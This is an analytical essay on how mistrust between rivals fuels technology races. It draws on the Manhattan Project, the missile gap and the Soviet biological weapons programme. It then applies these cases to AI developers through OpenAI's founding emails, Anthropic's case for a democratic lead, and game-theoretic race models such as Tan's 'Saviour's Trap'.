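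Scientists in the United States and Britain had good reason to fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb. Experiments by Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Germany led to the discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938, according to an article in The New York Review of Books. According to Physics World, the possibility of a race with German scientists was the main motive for those who joined the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, when it began in 1941.

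By the end of 1942, the Germans had decided that an atomic bomb project was unlikely to succeed, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. They continued some research but never built an industrial programme. The Allies went on worrying because the physicist Werner Heisenberg was working for the Nazi government. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, sent a mission called Alsos to find out how far the Germans had got. According to the Federation of American Scientists (1994), British scientists knew by the summer of 1943 that there would be no German bomb, but the Americans did not accept what the British told them.

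The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because of the German threat. *Rotblat Account* recalls General Leslie Groves, the project's director, saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat wrote this down some forty years later and vouched for the meaning of the remark, not its exact words. In an interview quoted in Underwood (2009), *Joseph Rotblat*, he said he stayed for several more months because the Germans might find a shortcut. This was deliberate worst-case planning, and it ended toward the end of 1944, when he learned that Germany had abandoned its project. He left Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, before Christmas.

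Few others on the bomb project questioned continuing, according to CERN Courier. Many told Rotblat they wanted to see whether their calculations were right, some that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others that they feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most were content to let someone else decide how to use their work. The first test took place on 16 July 1945, more than two months after Germany surrendered.

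Mistrust of Germany therefore explains the start of the project far better than its last eight months. If Groves meant what Rotblat heard, mistrust of the Soviet Union had partly replaced mistrust of Germany. Even without it, curiosity, ambition and the war with Japan would probably have kept the laboratory working.

Historians still disagree about the German nuclear project. The Federation of American Scientists says the German scientists quietly played down the possibility of a bomb to keep it from Hitler. Bernstein and Cassidy (*Physics Today*) call this a "self-serving story" that captured scientists made up after hearing about Hiroshima. The scientists had believed they were far ahead of the Allies. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* (Kant, 2002) describes disputes over whether Germany wanted a weapon at all and whether Heisenberg understood how one would work. The Allies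 overestimated German progress on either account, but they correctly judged what the German scientists would have done with more success only if Bernstein and Cassidy are right.

### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory, and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviets were opening a dangerous lead in missiles. The table below lists early estimates from the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. Its last row is an official estimate from September 1961, printed in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

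| Date of estimate | What it covered | CIA or joint estimate | Air Force estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1957 | Soviet ICBMs in 1960 | 100 | 500 |
| Early 1960 | Soviet ICBMs at the end of 1960 | 36 | Higher than the CIA's |
| September 1961 | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 |

The Soviet Union had deployed two ICBMs by the end of 1960. The United States had at least as many throughout the supposed missile gap, so Americans were worrying about catching up with a rival that was not ahead of them.

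Part of the error came from misreading the estimates. Until January 1960, analysts projected how many missiles the Soviets could build, which is a reasonable thing for military planners to do. Defense Secretary Thomas Gates then told Congress that the new estimate showed how many the Soviets would probably build. By then, politicians and newspapers had spent two years treating the possible number as a forecast, which turned the analysts' precaution into a public assumption of the worst about the Soviets.

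The evidence was also thin. In June 1961 the CIA (1961) acknowledged relying heavily on indirect evidence and on assumptions about how the Soviet military planned its weapons. British intelligence had much the same raw information but estimated the ICBM force more accurately because its analysts started from different assumptions. When better information arrived later in 1961, the American agencies cut their estimate sharply, as reasoned caution should lead people to do. But they still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBM launchers.

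Several parties gained from high estimates of Soviet missile strength. The Air Force stood to benefit from a larger Soviet threat, and its estimates were consistently higher than the other services'. John F. Kennedy, who ran for president in 1960 on the claim that the Soviets would be ahead in the early 1960s, preferred the Air Force's figures to the Eisenhower administration's. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that factories "were turning out missiles like sausages". When his son asked why he was exaggerating, he said what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power.

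The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), a talking paper, blames the crisis on the shock of Soviet progress in missiles and space, and says that intelligence estimates contributed to it without causing it. The CIA was defending its record and had reason to put it that way. The Arms Control Association is more critical of the Air Force and the Democrats, though it concedes that their motives are hard to establish. Mistrust explains why so many people found a Soviet lead believable, but not why the Air Force's estimates stayed above everyone else's, which fits institutional interest better.

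### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union started a biological weapons programme in 1928. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), no other country had one at the time. President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme on 25 November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed on 10 April 1972, banned the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons. American and Soviet negotiators had dropped on-site inspections from the British draft, so neither country could check the other's compliance.

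Soviet leaders had already approved a huge expansion of their own programme at the end of 1971. It grew to between 40 and 50 research, development and production sites, and some of its factories could have begun making thousands of tons of agents within a year of being ordered to.

Many people inside the Soviet biological weapons programme believed that the United States was cheating. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, considers distrust of Nixon's decision to end the American programme an important influence on the Soviet Union's decision about its own. Former weapons scientists told Zilinskas and Leitenberg, who wrote a history of the Soviet programme, that KGB officers had briefed them all that American work continued and that the Soviet Union had to match it. The Soviet health minister visited former American weapons laboratories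 in August 1972 and complained that the visit was superficial.

American agencies had given the Soviets reason for suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed them false information about American chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent kept telling them that a secret American programme still existed. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this in early 1971, and the deception ended by the middle of the year. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asks whether American intelligence had been a little too clever.

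The effect of the American deception is disputed. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that a 2012 history co-authored by Leitenberg said the deception may have reinforced an existing belief that the Americans were cheating. In 2014, Leitenberg concluded that it had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. He had interviewed former Soviet officials, and the Central Committee documents available to him never mentioned the deception. However, those documents date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision. His conclusion also concerns only the American deception, and Soviet leaders could have distrusted the United States for other reasons.

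Scientific ambition seems to have mattered at least as much. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Soviet leadership, wanted money to modernise Soviet biology, which had fallen far behind after the state suppressed genetics for decades. He is supposed to have said that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas says the quotation may be apocryphal, but reports that nearly all former weapons scientists saw Ovchinnikov as the programme's most influential backer. Ovchinnikov and his allies argued that the Americans would use genetic engineering to make weapons. Military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to win funds for projects that generals favoured, and its directors probably knew that the American programme had ended.

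Mistrust therefore made the programme easier to justify, and probably made many of its scientists willing to work on it. It cannot explain the original programme of 1928, and the leaders who knew most about the United States may have been the least mistrustful. The Russian archives that might settle the question remain closed.

Western suspicions of a Soviet biological weapons programme turned out to be correct. Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior official in the programme who later moved to the United States, says in PBS's *Plague War* that American and British intelligence were convinced it existed, while some scientists doubted it. The 2012 history describes American intelligence on the subject during the 1970s as meagre and often dubious, so the analysts may have been right with little good evidence.

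The Soviet government was less united in this deception than it looked from abroad. According to a presentation at the University of Maryland (2013), Alibekov brought the official denial to Victor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, in 1990, and Karpov replied, "I know that none of what is written here is true." Leitenberg adds that Soviet military officials routinely lied to their own leaders, although Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme and denied it to Western governments himself.

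### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Commercial AI developers know far more about one another than these governments did. They publish research and sell their models to the public, so a competitor can buy access and start testing the same day. Khrushchev could boast about missiles that nobody was able to count, but customers will soon complain if a company exaggerates what its product can do.

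Staff also move between AI companies, which lets a company learn about its rivals from people who worked for them. Several founders of Anthropic had worked at OpenAI, and engineers change employers often. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, could not hire Heisenberg's colleagues to learn about the German work. Former employees do not always make a rival look better, though. Some leave because they disagree with how a company treats safety, and what they know goes out of date as the company changes its methods.

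In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests that each had run on the other's models. The tests covered models that were already public, so they could not show how either company handled its unreleased ones.

The incentives also differ. The Air Force gained when Congress believed the United States was behind, whereas an AI company that wants investors usually has to appear to be ahead. But the company may still gain by describing its competitors as careless.

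Governments eventually corrected their estimates of the missile gap by finding and counting launch sites. Investigators could also find and count AI data centres, but this would not show how carefully a company trains its models. AI is closer here to the Soviet biological programme, whose laboratories and techniques could serve either medicine or weapons. The historical cases are therefore a better guide to secret government AI projects, and to models that companies keep for their own use, than to products anyone can buy.

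## How can the belief that one is the safer developer produce a race?

People who assume the worst about a rival often think they would handle the same technology better. If they also believe that someone will build it whatever they do, they may conclude that they should build it first. This "better us than them" argument has led people to start AI companies and to urge governments to seek a lead. People who accept it can end up racing one another even if none of them is greedy or hostile and all sincerely want to prevent a disaster.

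### Why OpenAI's founders wanted to beat Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to the entrepreneur Elon Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google already owned DeepMind, then a leading AI laboratory. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a non-profit holding the technology on the world's behalf. The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages that came out in Musk's later lawsuit or that OpenAI published.

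OpenAI began as a non-profit in December 2015. According to an email that OpenAI later made public, Altman had planned for its bylaws to require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

The founders' fear of DeepMind was mostly about intent. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". A few days earlier he had said it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors" and had called for urgency. He was deliberately planning for the worst case, at least about how fast DeepMind would move. The founders wrote very little about how DeepMind tested its systems, so the emails contain almost no evidence that it was careless.

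Mistrust supported different policies at different times. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, another founder, defended giving research away by arguing that many AI systems of similar ability could keep any one bad actor in check. But Ilya Sutskever, who led the research, had already told his colleagues that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, because someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware might otherwise use its work to build an unsafe system. In July 2017 Musk read about China's plans for AI and wrote that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop", which he thought might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed, and sketched a path from non-profit to for-profit company to government project.

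Two months later the founders began to suspect one another in the same way. Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create one, but they thought the company structure under discussion would let Musk become a dictator too. According to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*, Musk also wanted to be chief executive and grew frustrated when they objected. He left the board in February 2018 and later started his own AI company, xAI. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes xAI as an attempt to correct the faults Musk saw in OpenAI and Google.

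An argument for beating one dangerous laboratory had therefore helped create two more competitors. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each additional team lowers the safety level that all the teams settle at. The effect on the real industry is harder to judge, because other companies would probably have entered such a promising business anyway.

Transformer's newsletter article *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* presents the emails as evidence of long-standing mistrust. Private emails are better evidence of motive than press releases, but these became public through a lawsuit in which each side wanted to embarrass the other. The emails also show ordinary ambition. The founders worried about salaries, fundraising and being left behind, and Musk warned that everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance". In January 2018 Brockman called the moral high ground "our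 biggest tool". He also believed that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years.

### The promise to help a safer rival

Brockman also objected to racing in his January 2018 email, writing, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He said OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race.

That April OpenAI tried to turn this into a commitment by publishing a charter. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI also wrote in the charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

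A promise like this could stop a developer from racing for profit or fame against a competitor it trusted. It does much less to prevent racing caused by mistrust, because OpenAI would decide whether the other project was aligned with its values and careful enough. A developer that considers all its rivals reckless will never find one that qualifies. Brockman's belief that only OpenAI was on course to solve safety would have made the promise very hard to trigger.

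OpenAI repeated the commitment for several years. When it set up a profit-making company in 2019, it announced that it would merge with a suitable organisation even if investors received nothing. In 2023, *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the clause as one of the ways OpenAI had tried to give itself good incentives. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out the company's aims afresh in April 2026, and Euronews (2026) reports that it drops the promise to step aside. The old charter was still on OpenAI's website that June. Earlier in April, Altman had written on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things". He proposed sharing the technology widely so that no one person or group would control it, which would not require OpenAI to stop for anyone.

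### Anthropic and the case for a democratic lead

Anthropic describes its position as a bet that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be among those building the most advanced systems. Tan writes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that the company needs to be at the frontier to "maximize leverage" over the industry's safety standards.

The argument is strongest when several well-funded developers are close to building powerful AI and no government is going to stop them. If a careful developer quit then, the others would continue without it. If it stays in front, it can study the most capable models, and OpenAI credits this kind of study for its best safety work. Regulators are likely to listen to it, and competitors may copy its precautions. If its lead is large enough, it could also use some of it for testing before anyone caught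 up. It can do some good this way without being very safe, as long as it is safer than the company that would otherwise take its place.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) extends this reasoning from companies to countries. It argues that the political systems in which the most advanced AI appears will shape the rules for its use. Authoritarian governments have always needed many people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI might do that work instead. The paper also considers what would have happened if a Chinese laboratory had been the first to build a model like Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which can find weaknesses in software and combine them into attacks. The Chinese government would have had that ability before anyone else.

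The paper therefore recommends that the United States and its allies try to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It proposes tighter controls on advanced chips, measures to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones, and faster adoption of American AI at home and abroad. Anthropic says it supports safety talks with Chinese experts but expects them to go better when America is well ahead.

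Anthropic argues that a close race would make AI less safe. Companies that are nearly tied feel more pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives this some support, since its teams skimp more on safety when they are nearly equal. Chip controls also widen the gap by slowing the rival, so American companies would not have to hurry to gain their lead.

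A lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses some of it to be careful. Anthropic says a lead would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules, but this does not commit American companies to slow down once they have it, although Amodei did call for a slowdown in 2026. American companies also compete with one another, and a company two years ahead of China may be only two weeks ahead of its nearest American competitor.

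### The Saviour's Trap

Tan's paper, which first appeared in December 2025, shows how wanting to prevent a disaster can make a developer hurry. It models two players competing to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost, I, and, if the system is safe, collects its full value, V. The other player gets nothing. The probability that the system is safe, π, rises with the time spent on safety research. An unsafe system causes a catastrophe that costs each player D, whoever deployed it.

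Suppose both players would be equally safe. Deploying first is then worth πV − (1 − π)D − I, and coming second is worth −(1 − π)D. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both cases, so deploying first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however bad the catastrophe would be.

A player with no rival would deploy only if πV was greater than I + (1 − π)D. When V is between these two thresholds, the players deploy even though each expects a loss. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". For example, if I is 10, π is 0.8 and D is 60, a player with a rival will deploy once AGI is worth more than 12.5, while one without a rival would wait until it was worth more than 27.5.

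The "Saviour's Trap" arises when a player thinks its own system is more likely to be safe than its rival's. Deploying first then has an extra benefit, the harm the player expects to prevent by keeping the rival from going first. Tan calls this benefit the saviour premium and calculates it as D × (π<sub>self</sub> − π<sub>rival</sub>). If the player in the example thinks its rival's system has only a 0.7 chance of being safe, the premium is 6, and the player will deploy once AGI is worth more than 5. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, so that D was 120, the premium would be 12, which is more than the cost of deploying, so the player would rather go first even if AGI were worth nothing to it.

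A worse potential catastrophe makes players deploy sooner if each thinks it is the safer one, but has no effect on when they deploy if they think they are equally safe. The people who are most worried about AI and most doubtful of their rivals therefore have the strongest reason to race.

One of Tan's remedies is a treaty or contract under which the winner shares its gains. This would weaken the financial motive, but the saviour premium would remain, because it does not depend on who gets the money. Tan also suggests that the first player should post a sum that it forfeits if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, which could cancel the premium if the sum were large enough.

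Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will deploy if the player does not. The model therefore cannot show whether two players who each believed they were the safer developer would accept a joint pause. Tan cites public statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman as evidence that developers reason this way, but all three gain from being seen as the responsible choice.

### An illustration

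The following example uses invented numbers and has no prize for winning. Two developers want only to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible. Each has a 10% chance of causing one if it builds its system slowly and carefully, and a 15% chance if it hurries. But each believes that the other's chance is 30% at any pace. The first system finished decides the outcome. If both developers go at the same pace, each has a 50% chance of finishing first. If only one hurries, it has an 80% chance.

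| What the developer and its rival do | Risk the developer expects | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 20% | 10% |
| The developer hurries alone | 18% | 14% |
| The developer holds back alone | 26% | 14% |
| Both hurry | 22.5% | 15% |

If the rival holds back, the developer thinks hurrying will cut the total risk from 20% to 18%. If the rival hurries, the developer thinks hurrying too will cut the risk from 26% to 22.5%. Hurrying looks safer in both cases. The rival reasons the same way, so both hurry, and the true risk rises from 10% to 15%.

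The race happens entirely because each developer is wrong about the other. With accurate beliefs, neither would hurry, because hurrying would raise the risk from 10% to 14% if the rival held back and from 14% to 15% if the rival hurried.

The mistake does not have to be as large as 30%, because once a developer puts its rival's risk above about 23%, hurrying looks better whether its rival hurries or holds back. Between about 18% and 23%, the developer would do whatever it expected its rival to do, which makes the race a trust dilemma.

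Even at 30%, each developer would rather have both hold back, at an expected risk of 20%, than have both hurry, at 22.5%. By their own estimates, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both would gain from an agreement to go slowly. They could sign one without thinking better of each other's safety work, as long as each could check that the other was keeping to the agreed pace.

### Can both sides be right?

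If two developers each claim to be less likely than the other to lose control of the same kind of system, at least one is wrong. This mistake does not require vanity, because a developer knows its own precautions far better than a competitor's. Two equally careful companies could each honestly conclude that it is the safer one.

Two companies could both be right to think themselves the safer developer if they had different dangers in mind. One might be better at keeping its models under control, while the other was better at preventing criminals from misusing them. The world would then do best if they taught each other what they knew.

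Both sides can also be right to distrust each other's intentions. American and Chinese officials, for example, may both be correct that their own people would suffer if the other government gained a decisive advantage. Better information can settle a dispute about who is more careful, but it might only confirm these fears.

A developer has better grounds for thinking itself safer than a rival if outsiders reach that conclusion by running the same tests on both. Anthropic cites differences between American and Chinese laboratories in published safety testing. Such testing is more useful evidence than a company's opinion of its own character, though it leaves out unreleased models.

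Even a developer that really is safer may be wrong to hurry. Suppose the rival in the illustration does have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the rival keeps holding back, the developer cuts the overall risk from 20% to 18% by hurrying. If the rival speeds up in response, the overall risk rises to 22.5%. Hurrying therefore makes things worse if there is more than about a 44% chance that the rival will respond by speeding up. The case for hurrying is strongest when the rival is already going as fast as it can.

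The developer also has to judge its own risk correctly. If hurrying would raise that risk to 20%, not the 15% it expects, then hurrying against a rival that held back would increase the total risk from 20% to 22%, even though the rival was more dangerous. A company under commercial pressure could easily make an error of that size.

A careful developer can also help its less careful competitors. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, told Musk that OpenAI was too small to compete seriously with Google. He added that OpenAI might be "making things worse" by publishing its research, since Google could easily copy any advance and apply it on a larger scale. A safety-minded company that releases a strong product could likewise prompt its competitors to speed up.

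### The argument over an "entente"

In 2024 Amodei proposed an "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in AI by securing its chip supply, "scaling quickly" and restricting its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would combine military superiority with an offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. He expected that its adversaries would eventually do better to accept the offer than to keep competing.

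The physicist Max Tegmark attacked the strategy that October in *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024), arguing that if the West pursues it, China is virtually certain to follow, and both will cut corners. In an ordinary arms race, the winner ends up better off than the loser. Tegmark calls the AGI race a "suicide race" because researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so both sides lose if either one finishes. On this view, no developer is safe enough for it to matter much which one is safer.

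Tegmark wants countries to press ahead with "tool AI", meaning systems that people can control and use for specific purposes, and to require developers to prove that AGI is safe before they build it. Each government would adopt these standards for its own protection, as it does for medicines and aircraft. Neither China nor America would want a company to build something that could overthrow its leaders. If both governments saw the danger this way, neither would need to trust the other. In a later post, Tegmark described a camp within the AI safety community whose members think superintelligence is inevitable and would therefore like their own group to build it.

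One reader replied that the dispute depends on whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. The reader guessed that Amodei thinks permanent authoritarian rule is much more likely than loss of control unless someone acts to prevent it. Someone who believes this could accept a fair amount of technical risk to keep an authoritarian government from winning. Tegmark's argument also depends on a pessimistic view of control. People who think a careful laboratory can contain an AGI while learning how to make it safe will not agree that everyone who finishes the race loses.

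Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, defended racing in 2024, arguing that a "healthy lead" would give America time to make AI safe. It could use part of its lead for extra safety work at the most dangerous stage, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan assumes China would let America reach superintelligence without attacking first, and that America could then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses. It also assumes that the American government would care about safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. Like Katzke and Futerman, they also worry that winning the race could end democracy in the United States.

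These objections are stronger against a sprint for dominance than against Anthropic's proposal to lengthen the lead with chip controls, which could in principle leave American developers more time. China might still see the controls as an attempt to keep it permanently weak and take more risks to catch up, as the players who fell behind in the experimental race game did.

Rendall and colleagues suggest that a country that believes its methods are safer could instead share them with its rivals. No country gains if a rival loses control of superintelligence. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A developer that feared only its rival's carelessness could likewise share its safety techniques, and would have less reason to hurry if the rival adopted them. But a developer that feared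 its rival's intentions might not want to make the rival's AI more obedient.

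## Does knowing more about a rival make a race safer?

Developers who hurry because they cannot see what their rivals are doing may hurry less if they learn more, but this depends on what they learn. They could learn about a rival's capability, meaning how close it is to finishing, or about its safety, meaning how careful it is. Most mathematical models of races deal with capability, and in some of them learning more about it makes a disaster more likely. Information about safety is more relevant to mistrust, but researchers have studied it much less.

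### Knowing how strong everyone is

Armstrong and colleagues calculated the risk of disaster in their model under three conditions, which differ in what teams know about each other's capability and their own. The formula given earlier, s = µ/(e × n), holds when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They thought this was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Under private information, each team knows only its own capability. Under public information, every team knows everyone's.

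Private information leads weak teams to take risks. In a two-team race, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), or complete safety if that exceeds 1. A weak team would probably lose if it put safety first, so it gives up little by skimping on safety. A strong team expects to win anyway, and skimping would endanger its success.

Under public information, the leader's choice of safety level depends on the size of its lead. Suppose it leads in capability by Δ and chooses safety level s. To overtake, the runner-up would need a safety level below s − Δ, so winning would be worth less than s − Δ to it. Losing is worth s × (1 − e), where e is enmity. The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, and the leader chooses that level. With a lead of 0.3, the leader has a 30% chance of avoiding disaster under full enmity and a 60% chance if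 enmity is halved.

The table applies the formulas to two teams. As before, a high µ means that capability matters much more than cutting corners.

| Enmity (e) | µ | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if teams know only their own capability | Risk if teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
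| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The risk is lowest in every row when teams have no information, because a team that cannot tell whether it is behind cannot tell whether cutting corners would help. When µ is large, public information is riskier than private information, because private information is dangerous only if both teams are weak, which is rare, while public information is dangerous whenever the two teams are close. But when µ is 1 and enmity is moderate, the risk is 42% with public information and 56% with private information.

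Armstrong and colleagues concluded that teams should share what they know about capability when µ and enmity are both low, and keep it secret when either is high. They noted in a footnote that secrecy can get in the way of building trust, but their calculation does not include this drawback, which is serious if mistrust is part of the problem. In their model, each team correctly predicts how much safety a rival of a given capability will choose, so no team can wrongly suspect another of carelessness.

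### When the better team can lose

The best score always wins in that model, so a tiny improvement can decide a close race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. Their model has two competing states and a number m, called decisiveness, that sets how much a better score raises the chance of winning. If a state's score is 0.1 higher than its rival's, it wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 73% when m is 10 and more than 99% when m is 50.

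Learning a rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because the weaker one sees that cutting corners will not win it the race. States that discover they are close in capability cut corners much more. Which effect is larger depends on m. In an example with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is safer than private information when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. When m is low, cutting corners gains little even in a close race, so both states become careful once they know each other's capability.

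The extra danger from openness can be small. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, which describe the extreme case of infinite m, give a risk of about 49% under both private and public information with the same µ and enmity. In the table above, openness doubles the risk only when µ is 3 and enmity is full.

Emery-Xu and colleagues infer decisiveness from how sure people are of the route to success. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain, and the United States spent heavily to build a bomb quickly. If AI developers are as sure of rapid progress as many of their public forecasts suggest, they may be in the range of decisiveness where publishing capabilities does harm, but nobody has measured decisiveness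 for AI.

The historical evidence for this argument is mixed. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States could see that it was close behind and hurried to launch its own satellite within four months. South Africa hid its nuclear programme, built six weapons by 1990 and did not set off a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite the missile gap as a case in which private information led a state that thought it was behind to take risks. The missile gap fits their model less well, because states in the model know their own capability and have a realistic idea of the range their rival's might fall in, whereas the Americans believed in a Soviet force that did not exist.

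An extension of the model fits AI more closely by including the risk that the loser of a race also releases a dangerous system. When the loser's safety matters as much as the winner's, enmity is 0.9, and neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, both states choose only 55% as much safety as in the original model, because each bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness and more of its rival's. The exception is when their incentives in the original model were more than strong enough for complete safety.

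### When states can wait for a safer version

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that repeatedly choose whether to use a new technology or wait until they understand it better. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which its rival can see, and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. A state at level 3 can use the technology safely. Before then, it can use the most powerful version it can build or, at level 2, a weaker version it understands better. The powerful version is more likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, where e is the enmity between the states, and both states lose 1 if there is a disaster. Stafford and colleagues can therefore vary the states' knowledge, the danger of each version and the enmity independently.

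Suppose two states at level 2 are both waiting. Each expects to win half the time, so waiting is worth −e/2. If one of them uses the weaker version now, it ends the race with probability p, which includes a probability d of causing a disaster. Going early raises its payoff by e/2 whenever the race ends and lowers it by 1 in a disaster, so the state does better by going early when p × e is greater than 2d. If p is 0.5 and d is 0.05, it goes early when enmity is above 0.2.

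If engineers halve d to 0.025, a state hurries when enmity is above 0.1. Two states with enmity of 0.15 would previously have waited until the technology was completely safe, if the powerful version was too dangerous to consider. After the improvement, they use the technology early and run a risk of up to 5%. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. In one of their examples, with enmity at 0.3, neither state uses the most powerful version if it has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, but both use it at every stage if the chance falls below about 17%.

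Past that point, further improvements do reduce the risk, because the states are already going as fast as they can. In the model, this happens when the trade-off between safety and performance is mild. With no enmity, neither state would go early, but as d approaches zero, even slight enmity is enough to make both hurry. They rarely cause a disaster, but only because the technology is safe, and the loser still suffers whatever the winner does with its victory.

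This is some of the best formal support for the idea that fear of a rival's victory can drive a race by itself. But e measures how much a state minds losing, whatever the reason, so lost prestige or lost markets would have the same effect as fear of domination.

Stafford and colleagues also found that a close race can be safer than a lopsided one, which seems to contradict Emery-Xu and colleagues. The difference comes from the option to wait. Two evenly matched states each have a fair chance of winning later with a safer version, but a state that has fallen behind may gamble because it sees no other way to win. This happens when enmity is high and the weaker state's technology is good enough to win. If enmity is moderate or the technology is poor, the weaker state holds back, and the race becomes more dangerous when that state catches up.

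A state might also go early to stop a careless rival from going first. Stafford and colleagues tested whether their main results depended on this motive by changing the model so that a disaster hurt only the state that caused it. The main results still held.

Expectations matter more when the incentive to trade safety for performance is moderate. The states then avoid the riskiest choices only if each expects the other to do so, as in the trust dilemma described earlier. Stafford and colleagues report the lowest-risk outcome in these cases, so their results show how dangerous a race is when rivals coordinate. Rivals who mistrust each other could face more danger with the same technology and the same enmity.

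### Would competitors follow a company that slowed down?

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, studied firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Beyond a critical number, reaching AGI has a negative expected value for every firm, yet they all keep racing, because a firm that quit would still suffer from any catastrophe and would lose its chance of winning. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can make the outcome safer when there are few firms, because they spend some of the extra on safety.

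According to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, a firm that can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach should lead its competitors to slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. The researchers add that AI companies may ask for regulation partly because common rules would relieve the pressure to keep pace.

The study is a mathematical model, so it does not show how any real company has reacted to a competitor's restraint. The firms in the model slow down because a slower competitor puts less pressure on them, not because they have come to think better of one another. Mistrust matters when a competitor commits to slowing down, because a company that suspects the competitor of secretly continuing at full speed has no reason to respond.

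### Which models include doubt about a rival's care?

Most of the models vary how much a player minds losing or how far ahead it is, and give little or no insight into a player that wrongly thinks its rival is reckless.

| Model | What varies | Can doubt about a rival's care vary separately from the safety cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Capability, enmity, number of teams and what teams know about capability | No |
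| Emery-Xu and colleagues | The same except for the number of teams, plus decisiveness | Partly, in an extension where some states mind disasters less |
| Stafford and colleagues | Knowledge, enmity and the danger of each version | No |
| *To regulate or not* | Cost, speed and the chance that an unsafe developer suffers a setback | No |
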